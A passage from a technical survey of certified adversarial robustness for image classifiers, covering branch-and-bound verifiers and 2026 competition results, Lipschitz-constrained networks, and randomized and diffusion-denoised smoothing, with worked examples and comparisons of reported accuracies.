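The most successful verifiers keep the linear bounds, which are fast to compute, and split the problem into cases instead. This method, called branch and bound, picks an unstable ReLU and considers two cases, one in which its input is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier computes a new bound for each case, sets aside the cases whose bound is positive, and splits the rest again.

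In the two-input network the verifier might first split on ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If that neuron is off, it contributes 0, and the other neuron contributes at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5, which settles this case. If the neuron is on, it contributes x₁ + x₂, and the sum with the other neuron's upper line is

x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1,

which still reaches 3. The verifier therefore splits this case on the second neuron. With both neurons on, their sum is 2x₁, and with only the first on, it is x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 in both cases and the proof is complete.

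On the one-input network, a single split is enough for even IBP to certify the prediction. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron's input lies in [−1, 0], so its output is 0 and the interval bound on the margin rises to 0.5. The other half works the same way.

Splitting makes the method complete, because a solver can find the exact minimum once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. The worst case still takes exponential time, but a positive bound found while 50 ReLUs are not yet fixed settles up to 2⁵⁰ combinations at once.

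The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which won the verifier competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The α refers to the adjustable slopes and the β to how the tool uses the splits. In the one-input example, the condition "the first neuron is on" means x ≥ 0, which shrinks the input range. For a neuron deep in a network, the same kind of condition can describe a complicated region of inputs that is hard to search directly.

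The tool avoids this by using a multiplier β ≥ 0. When z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin m cannot raise it, so any lower bound on m − βz is also a lower bound on m. Suppose the linear bound is 0.5 + x on [−1, 1] and the case contains only x ≥ 0. The minimum over the whole interval is −0.5. Subtracting 1 · x leaves the constant 0.5, which is positive, so the case is verified. The tool searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound. It also adds constraints that link several neurons, and for smaller networks it can pass the problem to an integer-programming solver.

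A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons, which works well only when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while halving 784 pixel ranges gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Results reported by Ladner and colleagues fit this. Agate, a tool that combined IBP with input splitting, proved 85 of the 139 true properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. On a malware-classification task with about 4,000 inputs, it proved none of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Agate was an unfinished first version, so some of its failures may be due to the software rather than the method.

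### Time limits and the answer "unknown"

In practice the user sets a time limit. If the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample by then, it returns "unknown".

The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores 0, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are correct. Whoever proposes a set of test cases chooses the time limits, typically one or two minutes per image, and the limits for a whole set should add up to no more than six hours.

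Some cases remain undecided even with much longer time limits. One set in the competition comes from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, and those runs took about 35 days of machine time in total.

Of the six networks, the one with the most timeouts was a wide network for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. It classified 85.37% of the unchanged images correctly. The verifier proved 60.28% of all images robust and timed out on 14.33%, which leaves 10.76% that the network classified correctly but that have adversarial examples. Robust accuracy therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. For the other five networks, the verifier timed out on 1.3% to 6.6% of images.

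### What verifiers can handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 test cases (94%) in the regular track of the 2026 competition. Nearly a third of the cases come from one set of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs each, so the overall share overstates the method's performance, and the results for individual sets are more informative.

| Networks | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN | How the cases were chosen |
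|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | Ten safety properties, five inputs |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | Radius 1/255, without easy proofs or images that an attack broke |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | Without images that plain CROWN can prove |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | A similar selection |
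| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

These shares count counterexamples as well as proofs, so they are not certified accuracies. Three of the five sets also leave out the easiest images, so a verifier would find a proof or a counterexample for a larger share of an ordinary test set.

The tools have improved considerably since Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the family of collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Run times then ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case.

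The result for VGG-16 is less impressive than the network's 138 million parameters suggest, because the difficulty of verification depends on how many neurons become unstable, and changing a single pixel leaves most of them stable. The 18 proofs show that the software can process a network of this size, but not that it could certify VGG-16 at the radii researchers use for smaller image classifiers.

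For the vision transformers, another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images. These results don't establish that the proofs are correct, because the set's developers had removed every image on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. A program that declared every image robust would probably get full marks too. ACT was also penalized for ten answers on other sets. The 61.5% from α,β-CROWN is the safer indication of what is possible on these transformers, which are tiny, with two or three layers.

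SuperSimple, one of the entrants, helps show how much branch and bound adds to the bounds themselves. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branch and bound if these fail. It produced 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On the malware networks it settled 149 of 150 cases, so branch and bound could settle at most one more. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 adversarial examples and proved nothing, which is unsurprising because the selection had removed the images that plain CROWN can prove. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the overall difference.

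For image classifiers with a few million parameters, a verifier can prove or disprove robustness at small ℓ∞ radii for most images within minutes, but it has to start again for each new image or radius.

### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate avoids this repetition. It uses a single number for the whole network, the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, then for any two inputs

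|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

The margin at x′ is therefore at least m(x) − L‖x′ − x‖, which stays positive as long as

‖x′ − x‖ < m(x)/L.

The certified radius is m(x)/L, where L must be proven to be at least the steepest slope. CLEVER uses the same formula but estimates the steepest slope from samples, so its radius is not a certificate.

The usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of its layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. In ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU has constant 1.

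In the example network, the first layer maps x to (x, −x), which has length √2|x|, so the layer's norm is √2. The last layer has weights −1 and −1, so its norm is also √2. Multiplying the two norms gives L ≤ 2 and a certified radius of 1.5/2 = 0.75. This certificate is valid, but its radius is smaller than the 1 that the task requires and is half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is 1.5.

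The actual slope of the margin is 1, not 2. The product assumes that the first and last layers stretch most in the same direction. Here the two directions are at right angles, and only one neuron is on at a time.

In deep networks, the product of the layer norms can be too large to certify a useful radius. Ten layers with norm 2 give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so even a margin of 10 yields a radius below 0.01. According to Brau and colleagues, every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but the product usually overestimates it badly.

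### Several classes and other norms

A network with several classes outputs a vector of scores, F, and it is the constant of F that the layers supply. Suppose that F has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2. If the input moves by a distance δ, the score vector moves by at most Lδ. The difference between the correct class's score and a rival's score is that vector multiplied by a vector with one entry 1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference changes by at most √2 · Lδ. It cannot reach zero before δ equals

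margin/(√2 · L).

With L = 1 and scores of 3, 2 and 0.5, the margin is 1 and the certified radius is about 0.71.

Brau and colleagues give the general version for other norms. If L is the ℓ∞ constant, the factor √2 becomes 2, because one score can fall by Lδ while the other rises by the same amount. But nearly all the constructions they describe control the ℓ2 constant, and an ℓ2 certificate covers little in ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

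The main advantage of this approach is that it needs little computation once L is known. The scores from one ordinary run of the network give the certified radius directly, with no solver or time limit. The approach also gives a radius for each input rather than a yes or no at one chosen ε.

### Building a network with a known constant

These certificates become useful if the designer fixes L in advance. The standard method is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which means it never increases the distance between two inputs. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then 1, however many layers there are.

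Normalising a network after training does not increase its certified radius. Dividing both layers of the example network by √2, and its bias by 2, leaves every prediction unchanged and gives L ≤ 1. But it also halves the margin at the original input, to 0.75, so the certified radius is still 0.75. The network has to learn large margins during training, while the constraint is in force.

The best weight matrices to use are orthogonal ones, which preserve lengths exactly. A matrix that keeps one direction at full length and shrinks the others also has norm 1, but the bound is loose for most changes to the input. One of the three ways Brau and colleagues describe to obtain suitable layers is to add a penalty to the training loss for departing from orthogonality. This brings the matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't strictly guarantee the Lipschitz constant.

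The most common way to keep the norm of each weight matrix at most 1 is to compute the matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that guarantees this bound. For example, subtracting the transpose (the mirror image across the diagonal) of any square matrix θ from θ and applying the matrix exponential always gives an orthogonal matrix, which has norm 1. In the 2 × 2 case, this matrix is a rotation, and training changes only its angle.

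The third way starts from orthogonal matrices and adjusts each training step so that they remain orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this method to build much larger networks. At each step, it multiplies the matrices by a short approximation of a matrix exponential to keep them orthogonal. Once per pass through the training data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to stop small errors from building up.

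They also had to replace the usual convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing.

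According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, while LipNeXt reaches one to two billion on ImageNet. That is hundreds of times larger than the residual networks in the verifier competition, but the two are not directly comparable. Verifiers work on existing trained networks, usually in ℓ∞, whereas LipNeXt's certificates apply only to its own architecture and in ℓ2.

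### Why attention does not fit

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, rely on attention, and standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes its input as tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products of the tokens with each other, so the layer's sensitivity to small changes can grow without limit as the token values get larger.

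A layer with two tokens shows the effect. Let each token be a single number, p and q, and set all the learned weights to 1. The first output is an average of p and q in which q has the weight

1/(1 + exp(p² − pq)).

At p = 0 both tokens have a weight of one half, and the slope of the output with respect to p is 1/2 + q²/4. The slope is 25.5 for q = 10 and 2,500.5 for q = 100. It grows without bound as q increases, so the layer has no Lipschitz constant to put into the product.

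One substitute replaces the dot products in attention with negative squared distances between tokens. It has a Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with sequence length. Another replaces every part of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that has been certified in this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The obstacle applies only to certificates that use one constant for all possible inputs. Inside a small ball around a given image, the tokens can change only a little and the slope stays bounded, so linear relaxation still works. α,β-CROWN certified images this way for the two vision transformers in the competition, though neither has more than 76,000 parameters.

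## Certificates from adding random noise

Bound propagation has to follow a change to the input through every layer of a network, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. It takes any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a new one from it. This smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of the input:

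g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is highest.

Here η is Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ.

Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to build the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their proof relied on inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of protecting individuals' data, and gave smaller radii than the method allows. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that this kind of argument can prove.

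### The radius and where it comes from

Let p be the probability that f returns the leading class on a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, then g gives the same answer at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for p = 0.9, 0.58 for p = 0.99 and 0.77 for p = 0.999. The theorem holds for any f, regardless of its architecture or number of layers.

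To see why the guarantee holds, suppose an attacker shifts the input by a distance d, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies with it. Before the shift, a share p of the cloud fell in the region that f assigns to the leading class. If more than half of the cloud is in that region after the shift, g keeps its answer. Of all the regions that could have held the share p, the proof considers the one that would lose the most of the cloud in the shift.

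Let s be a point's position along the direction of the attack, measured from the original input. The shift multiplies the density of noisy copies at that point by

exp((2ds − d²) / 2σ²),

which grows with s. The worst region therefore consists of the points with the smallest s. It is everything on one side of a flat boundary at s = t, and it holds a share p of the original cloud when t = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the shift it holds Φ((t − d)/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than t. So the certified radius is t.

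The same argument shows that R is the largest radius provable from p alone, because the base classifier could have exactly that flat boundary, and its smoothed version would then change its answer just beyond R. If f is linear, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary.

For other classifiers, R is usually smaller than the true radius. The two-neuron network with c = 1.5 answers correctly whenever |x| < 1.5. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of x = 0 stays in that range with probability 0.9973, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.78 = 1.39. The true radius of the smoothed classifier is almost exactly 1.5. The certified radius is smaller because the theorem must also hold when the region of correct answers is bounded on only one side, whereas this region is bounded on both. For the unsmoothed network, IBP and the product of layer norms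 both certified only 0.75.

More information about f can therefore give a larger radius. The simplest addition is a limit on the runner-up. If the leading class has probability at least p and every other class at most q, Cohen and colleagues' general formula is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.77σ, while the simpler formula gives 0.25σ because it assumes that one other class could have all of the remaining 0.4. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius that also uses Lipschitz continuity. Cohen and colleagues point to later proofs that smoothing itself makes Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by that constant gives the simpler formula, σΦ⁻¹(p).

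### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used these steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
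4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new noisy copies because reusing the first votes would overestimate the probability of a class that won partly by luck. Choosing the wrong class in the first step does little harm, since its estimated probability will most likely fall short of one half and the program will abstain.

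The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. For an observed count of k, this is the value of p at which a count of k or more has probability α. Any smaller p would make a count that high less likely.

The table gives the certified radius for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. If f returned the leading class with probability exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.58.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
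|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The last column is a hard limit. Even if f returned the same class for every input, so that g was robust at any distance, n unanimous votes would show only that p is at least α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, and the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ. The limit rises very slowly with more samples. Cohen and colleagues say 4σ requires roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. Reaching 5σ would take 24 million.

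The number of samples can limit the certified radius more than the theorem does. On the two-neuron network, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the radius that the exact p would justify from 1.39 to about 1.47. But 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.95 at σ = 0.25, so in practice the certified radius shrinks.

### What the certificate covers

Unlike a verifier's proof, which covers the network itself, a smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. It can hold at x even if the base classifier f misclassifies x or has adversarial examples very close to it, as long as f classifies most noisy copies of x correctly. Certifying g and then deploying f therefore provides no guarantee. *Position* (2025), a critique of what certificates imply for security, likewise describes smoothing as turning the model into a different classifier and certifying that one.

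The guarantee is also statistical. For each input, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate. Such errors come from the random draw of noise, and the limit is the same for easy and difficult images. Over 10,000 images, one would expect at most ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy, though they found that correcting for false certificates made a negligible difference when α, the permitted chance of error, was small. The 0.1% limit applies to a single run, so someone who repeats the procedure and keeps the largest radius has a higher chance of error.

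A deployed system cannot compute g either, so it takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies and abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead. With 100 copies, two competing classes and α = 0.001, that class needs at least 67 votes. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' program abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make abstention much more common without leaving the certified ball. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. In the worst case, a shift of 0.55 lowers the leading class's probability from 0.99 to 0.55. The exact g still answers correctly, but a vote over 100 copies will nearly always abstain. The certificate rules out a change in g's answer but not an abstention by the vote, so a user who needs an answer every time has to certify a smaller radius, within which the leading class stays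 well ahead.

Like most Lipschitz certificates, a Gaussian smoothing certificate covers an ℓ2 ball but guarantees only a small ℓ∞ radius. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has 150,528 colour values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0013, a third of one step on the 256-level scale. Other noise distributions suit other norms, such as ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which a classifier smoothed with uniform noise had a certified accuracy of 53.6% on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5.

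Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, smoothing needs a lot of computation for every input. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images of the validation set would take over 1,500 hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Prediction alone is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies.

### How much noise to add

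For a given p, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p and eventually makes g wrong. With σ = 3, the two-neuron network classifies noisy copies of x = 0 correctly only 38% of the time, so g misclassifies x = 0 even though the network itself gets it right.

Cohen and colleagues measured the same trade-off on 500 ImageNet images. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.0, a radius that σ = 0.25 cannot certify with any realistic number of samples. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value by all 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

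The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector on a full-size ImageNet image has length 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97, while the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 0.95. A network trained only on clean images may therefore classify noisy ones poorly. When Lin and colleagues applied smoothing with σ = 0.5 to an ImageNet classifier trained without noise, the smoothed classifier labeled only 0.4% of test images correctly without abstaining. Training on noisy images raised this to 56.5%. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radii are useful only if that classifier is accurate on noisy images.

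Higher resolution allows a larger certified ℓ2 radius but does not protect against bigger changes per pixel. If each pixel of a 56 × 56 image becomes a block of 4 × 4 pixels, averaging over the block reduces the noise's standard deviation by three quarters. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the σ, and the certified radius grows by the same factor. But changing every pixel by a given amount also produces four times the ℓ2 distance in the larger image.

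### Removing the noise first

Training a special classifier for every noise level takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced an alternative, which places a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier. But the early denoisers were poor, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 33%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

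Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to reconstruct images from noise. Diffusion models mix a shrunken image with noise, while smoothing adds noise to the full image, so the two have to be matched. If step t of the diffusion process keeps a share αₜ of the image's variance and fills the rest with noise, the right step is the one where

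σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ.

The program multiplies the noisy image by √αₜ, runs the diffusion model on it once, and passes the result to the classifier. Neither model needs further training.

Running the diffusion model once worked better than the usual gradual process of many steps. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the gradual process adds sharp details that can belong to a different object. On CIFAR-10, a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise between steps, did better than a single step but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy. Training on many noise levels also improved accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a classifier was right 60.1% of the time when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained on that noise level alone, and 72.3% of the time when the denoiser was trained on the full range.

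Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 noisy copies each. The table gives the percentage certified at each ℓ2 radius.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros result from the sampling limit and are not evidence about the classifier's robustness. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, the limit is 3.20σ, or 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20 for the three noise levels. Papers often report the result for the best σ at each radius, which here would be 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1%, 29.5% and 13.1%, but no single classifier in the table achieves all five.

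At radius 0.5, the best earlier certified accuracy was 57%. At radius 3.0, however, an earlier method did better, with 23.4%, because the diffusion model tends to invent content when the noise is heavy. Part of the improvement at small radii came from classifiers pretrained on larger datasets. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a classifier with extra pretraining data reached 63.0%, and one without it reached 55.7%. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images raised its accuracy to 63.8%, so the extra data was not essential in that setting.

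### ImageNet results in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to correct the denoiser's mistakes. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) drew random noise for each training image, adjusted it by gradient ascent so that the classifier was more likely to misclassify the denoised result, and fine-tuned the classifier on that result. They reported the highest certified accuracies of the three studies below, which all use ordinary sampling. Each figure is for the best σ at that radius.

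| Study | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Noisy copies | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 10,000 | 100 |

With 100 test images, the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it does not establish an improvement over 71.1%. The increase at radius 3.0 from 13.1% to 29% is too large to be chance, but the lead over the earlier 23.4% could be. Hedayatnia and colleagues also reran the 2022 method with their own smaller classifier, both with and without fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images. The fine-tuned version reached 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at 3.0. Comparing the new training method with this version is fairer and suggests a moderate improvement.

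These accuracies require a lot of computation. Each certificate in the 2025 study needs 10,000 noisy copies, and every copy passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Carlini and colleagues reported a latency of 1.5 seconds per image for a similar pair of models, running 32 images at a time on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, one certificate takes about four hours if the 1.5 seconds is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a batch of 32.

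In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) avoided the separate denoiser by training one model to classify noisy images in a single pass. They reported certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, with inference using 85 times less compute on average. If these figures hold up, their approach is more practical than adding further steps to the denoiser.

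*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead denoises in several guided steps. Because this process is random, it can be repeated on each noisy copy, with the base classifier taking a majority vote over the results. Moving from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. This is less surprising under a simple model in which the votes are independent. If each vote is right 90% of the time, a majority of five is right 99% of the time, which nearly doubles the radius, but when each vote is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 32%.

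*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to remove the need for one σ for all inputs. This is difficult because the theorem compares two noise distributions of the same width. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who shifts the input may also change σ, so the proof has to cover that change.

Other researchers try to reduce the number of samples. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, standard smoothing with noise training took 123.5 seconds per image and certified 45.4% of images at radius 0.5. Voracek's method, which uses more efficient confidence bounds, took 24.9 seconds and certified 45.6%. It still samples the real classifier, so it gives the same kind of guarantee.

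Lin and colleagues reported 58.2% at that radius for their own method, which took 10.8 seconds and used no noise training. It replaces runs of the network on noisy inputs with a linear approximation around the original input, then samples from a probability distribution fitted to that approximation. The confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, which appears to be very large. They reported 67.0% at radius 0, whereas direct sampling of a classifier trained without noise gave 0.4%. The method's figures therefore should not count as certified accuracy for the smoothed classifier.

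Two 2026 papers propose methods with an explicitly weaker guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, and uses a separate set of inputs to calibrate how far its predictions can be trusted. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also proposes substitutes that need less computation, with what it calls marginal guarantees. Standard smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate for each input separately, whereas a marginal guarantee limits only the average error over inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration data. It can therefore fail much more often on a particular kind of image, or on inputs that an attacker has chosen.

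## Why the two numbers differ on the same network

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very small or very large, even for networks with the same architecture. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with several methods and measured both accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations. In the table, PGD stands for adversarial training with PGD, IBP for training on a worst-case loss computed from interval bounds, and MTL-IBP for training on a weighted mixture of the adversarial and IBP losses.

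| Training | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% | about 36 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61 |

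For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, the two figures almost determine robust accuracy. For the PGD network at 2/255, they leave nearly everything open.

### What the gap consists of

The gap is the share of undecided images. Some of them have an adversarial example that the attack missed. The others are robust, but the verifier failed to prove it, either because its bounds were too loose or because it ran out of time. So

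gap = (accuracy under attack − robust accuracy) + (robust accuracy − certified accuracy).

Missed adversarial examples make up the first bracket. Loose bounds and time limits make up the second.

Robust accuracy is usually unknown, so nobody can simply read off the two brackets. But a researcher can learn a lot by keeping the network and the images fixed and changing one tool at a time:

- If a tighter verifier proves more images robust, loose bounds caused that part of the gap.
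- If the same verifier proves more images robust when it has longer, the time limit caused it.
- If a stronger attack or a complete verifier finds new adversarial examples, the first attack missed them.

A timeout by itself doesn't identify the cause, because the image may have an adversarial example that the verifier would have found later.

### Loose bounds

Mao and colleagues tried three verifiers on their certifiably trained networks at 2/255. They started with plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the output. They then ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound tool, for up to 1,000 seconds on each image that the other two had failed to certify.

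On the MTL-IBP network, IBP certified 0.62% of the images, CROWN-IBP 23.31% and MN-BaB 64.41%. With IBP alone, the gap between empirical and certified accuracy would have been 67.07 points. Better bounds and splitting removed 63.79 of these, so at least 95% of that gap came from loose bounds. On the IBP-trained network, the same three verifiers certified 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99%, so there was little looseness to remove. The IBP-trained network therefore ranks far ahead of the MTL-IBP network when IBP is the verifier, but eight points behind it when MN-BaB is.

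Unstable neurons, which can switch on or off within the perturbation set, help explain the difference. Mao and colleagues estimated their number by running each network on 50 random points in the set and counting the neurons that switched. The true number lies between this count and the one from interval bounds, because sampling can miss switches and interval bounds can include switches that never happen. For the IBP-trained network the two counts were close, with 0.97% of all neurons unstable by sampling and 1.26% by interval bounds. For the MTL-IBP network they were 1.53% and 3.42%, so the interval bounds counted many neurons as unstable that did not switch in the samples. Few neurons were unstable in either network, which limits the cases that branch and bound must check to a manageable number.

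The remaining 3.28 points are harder to assign to a cause. The attack on this network combined PGD with a search by MN-BaB itself, so it is unlikely to have missed adversarial examples that are easy to find. Adding a second branch-and-bound verifier, OVAL, would not have helped much. In a comparison on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on only 15, so combining their proofs would add at most 0.15 points. But the two tools work on the same principles, and an image that neither can verify may still be robust.

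### What "about 0%" means

Mao and colleagues based the certified figures for the PGD-trained networks on the first ten test images, running the verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image on each network. It certified none of them, which they attribute to the time limit. A full test at 2/255 would take 103 days on one machine if the verifier ran to the limit on all 8,867 images that the PGD network classifies correctly.

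Ten images give only a rough estimate of what the verifier could prove. If it could certify a quarter of all images within the time limit, a random sample of ten would still contain no certified image about 6% of the time. More importantly, a timeout doesn't show that an image is not robust. On this network, 72.41% of test images are still classified correctly under the attack, so its robust accuracy could be anything up to that figure, and the ten timeouts do not narrow the range.

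Timeouts are unsurprising for such a network, because adversarial training leaves more neurons unstable than certified training does. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, left about three times as many unstable neurons as IBP training. The EDAC network had 98.95% accuracy under attack, but the verifier again certified none of the first ten images.

The two groups of networks also faced different attacks. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and a combination of PGD and MN-BaB on the certifiably trained ones. They describe the two attacks as similar in strength, with the combination slightly stronger on certifiably trained networks. The difference in attacks matters little for the five-point gap at 2/255. But at 8/255 the MTL-IBP network leads the PGD network by only 0.09 points, or nine images, which is too little to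 rank them when the attacks differ.

### Small networks with a known answer

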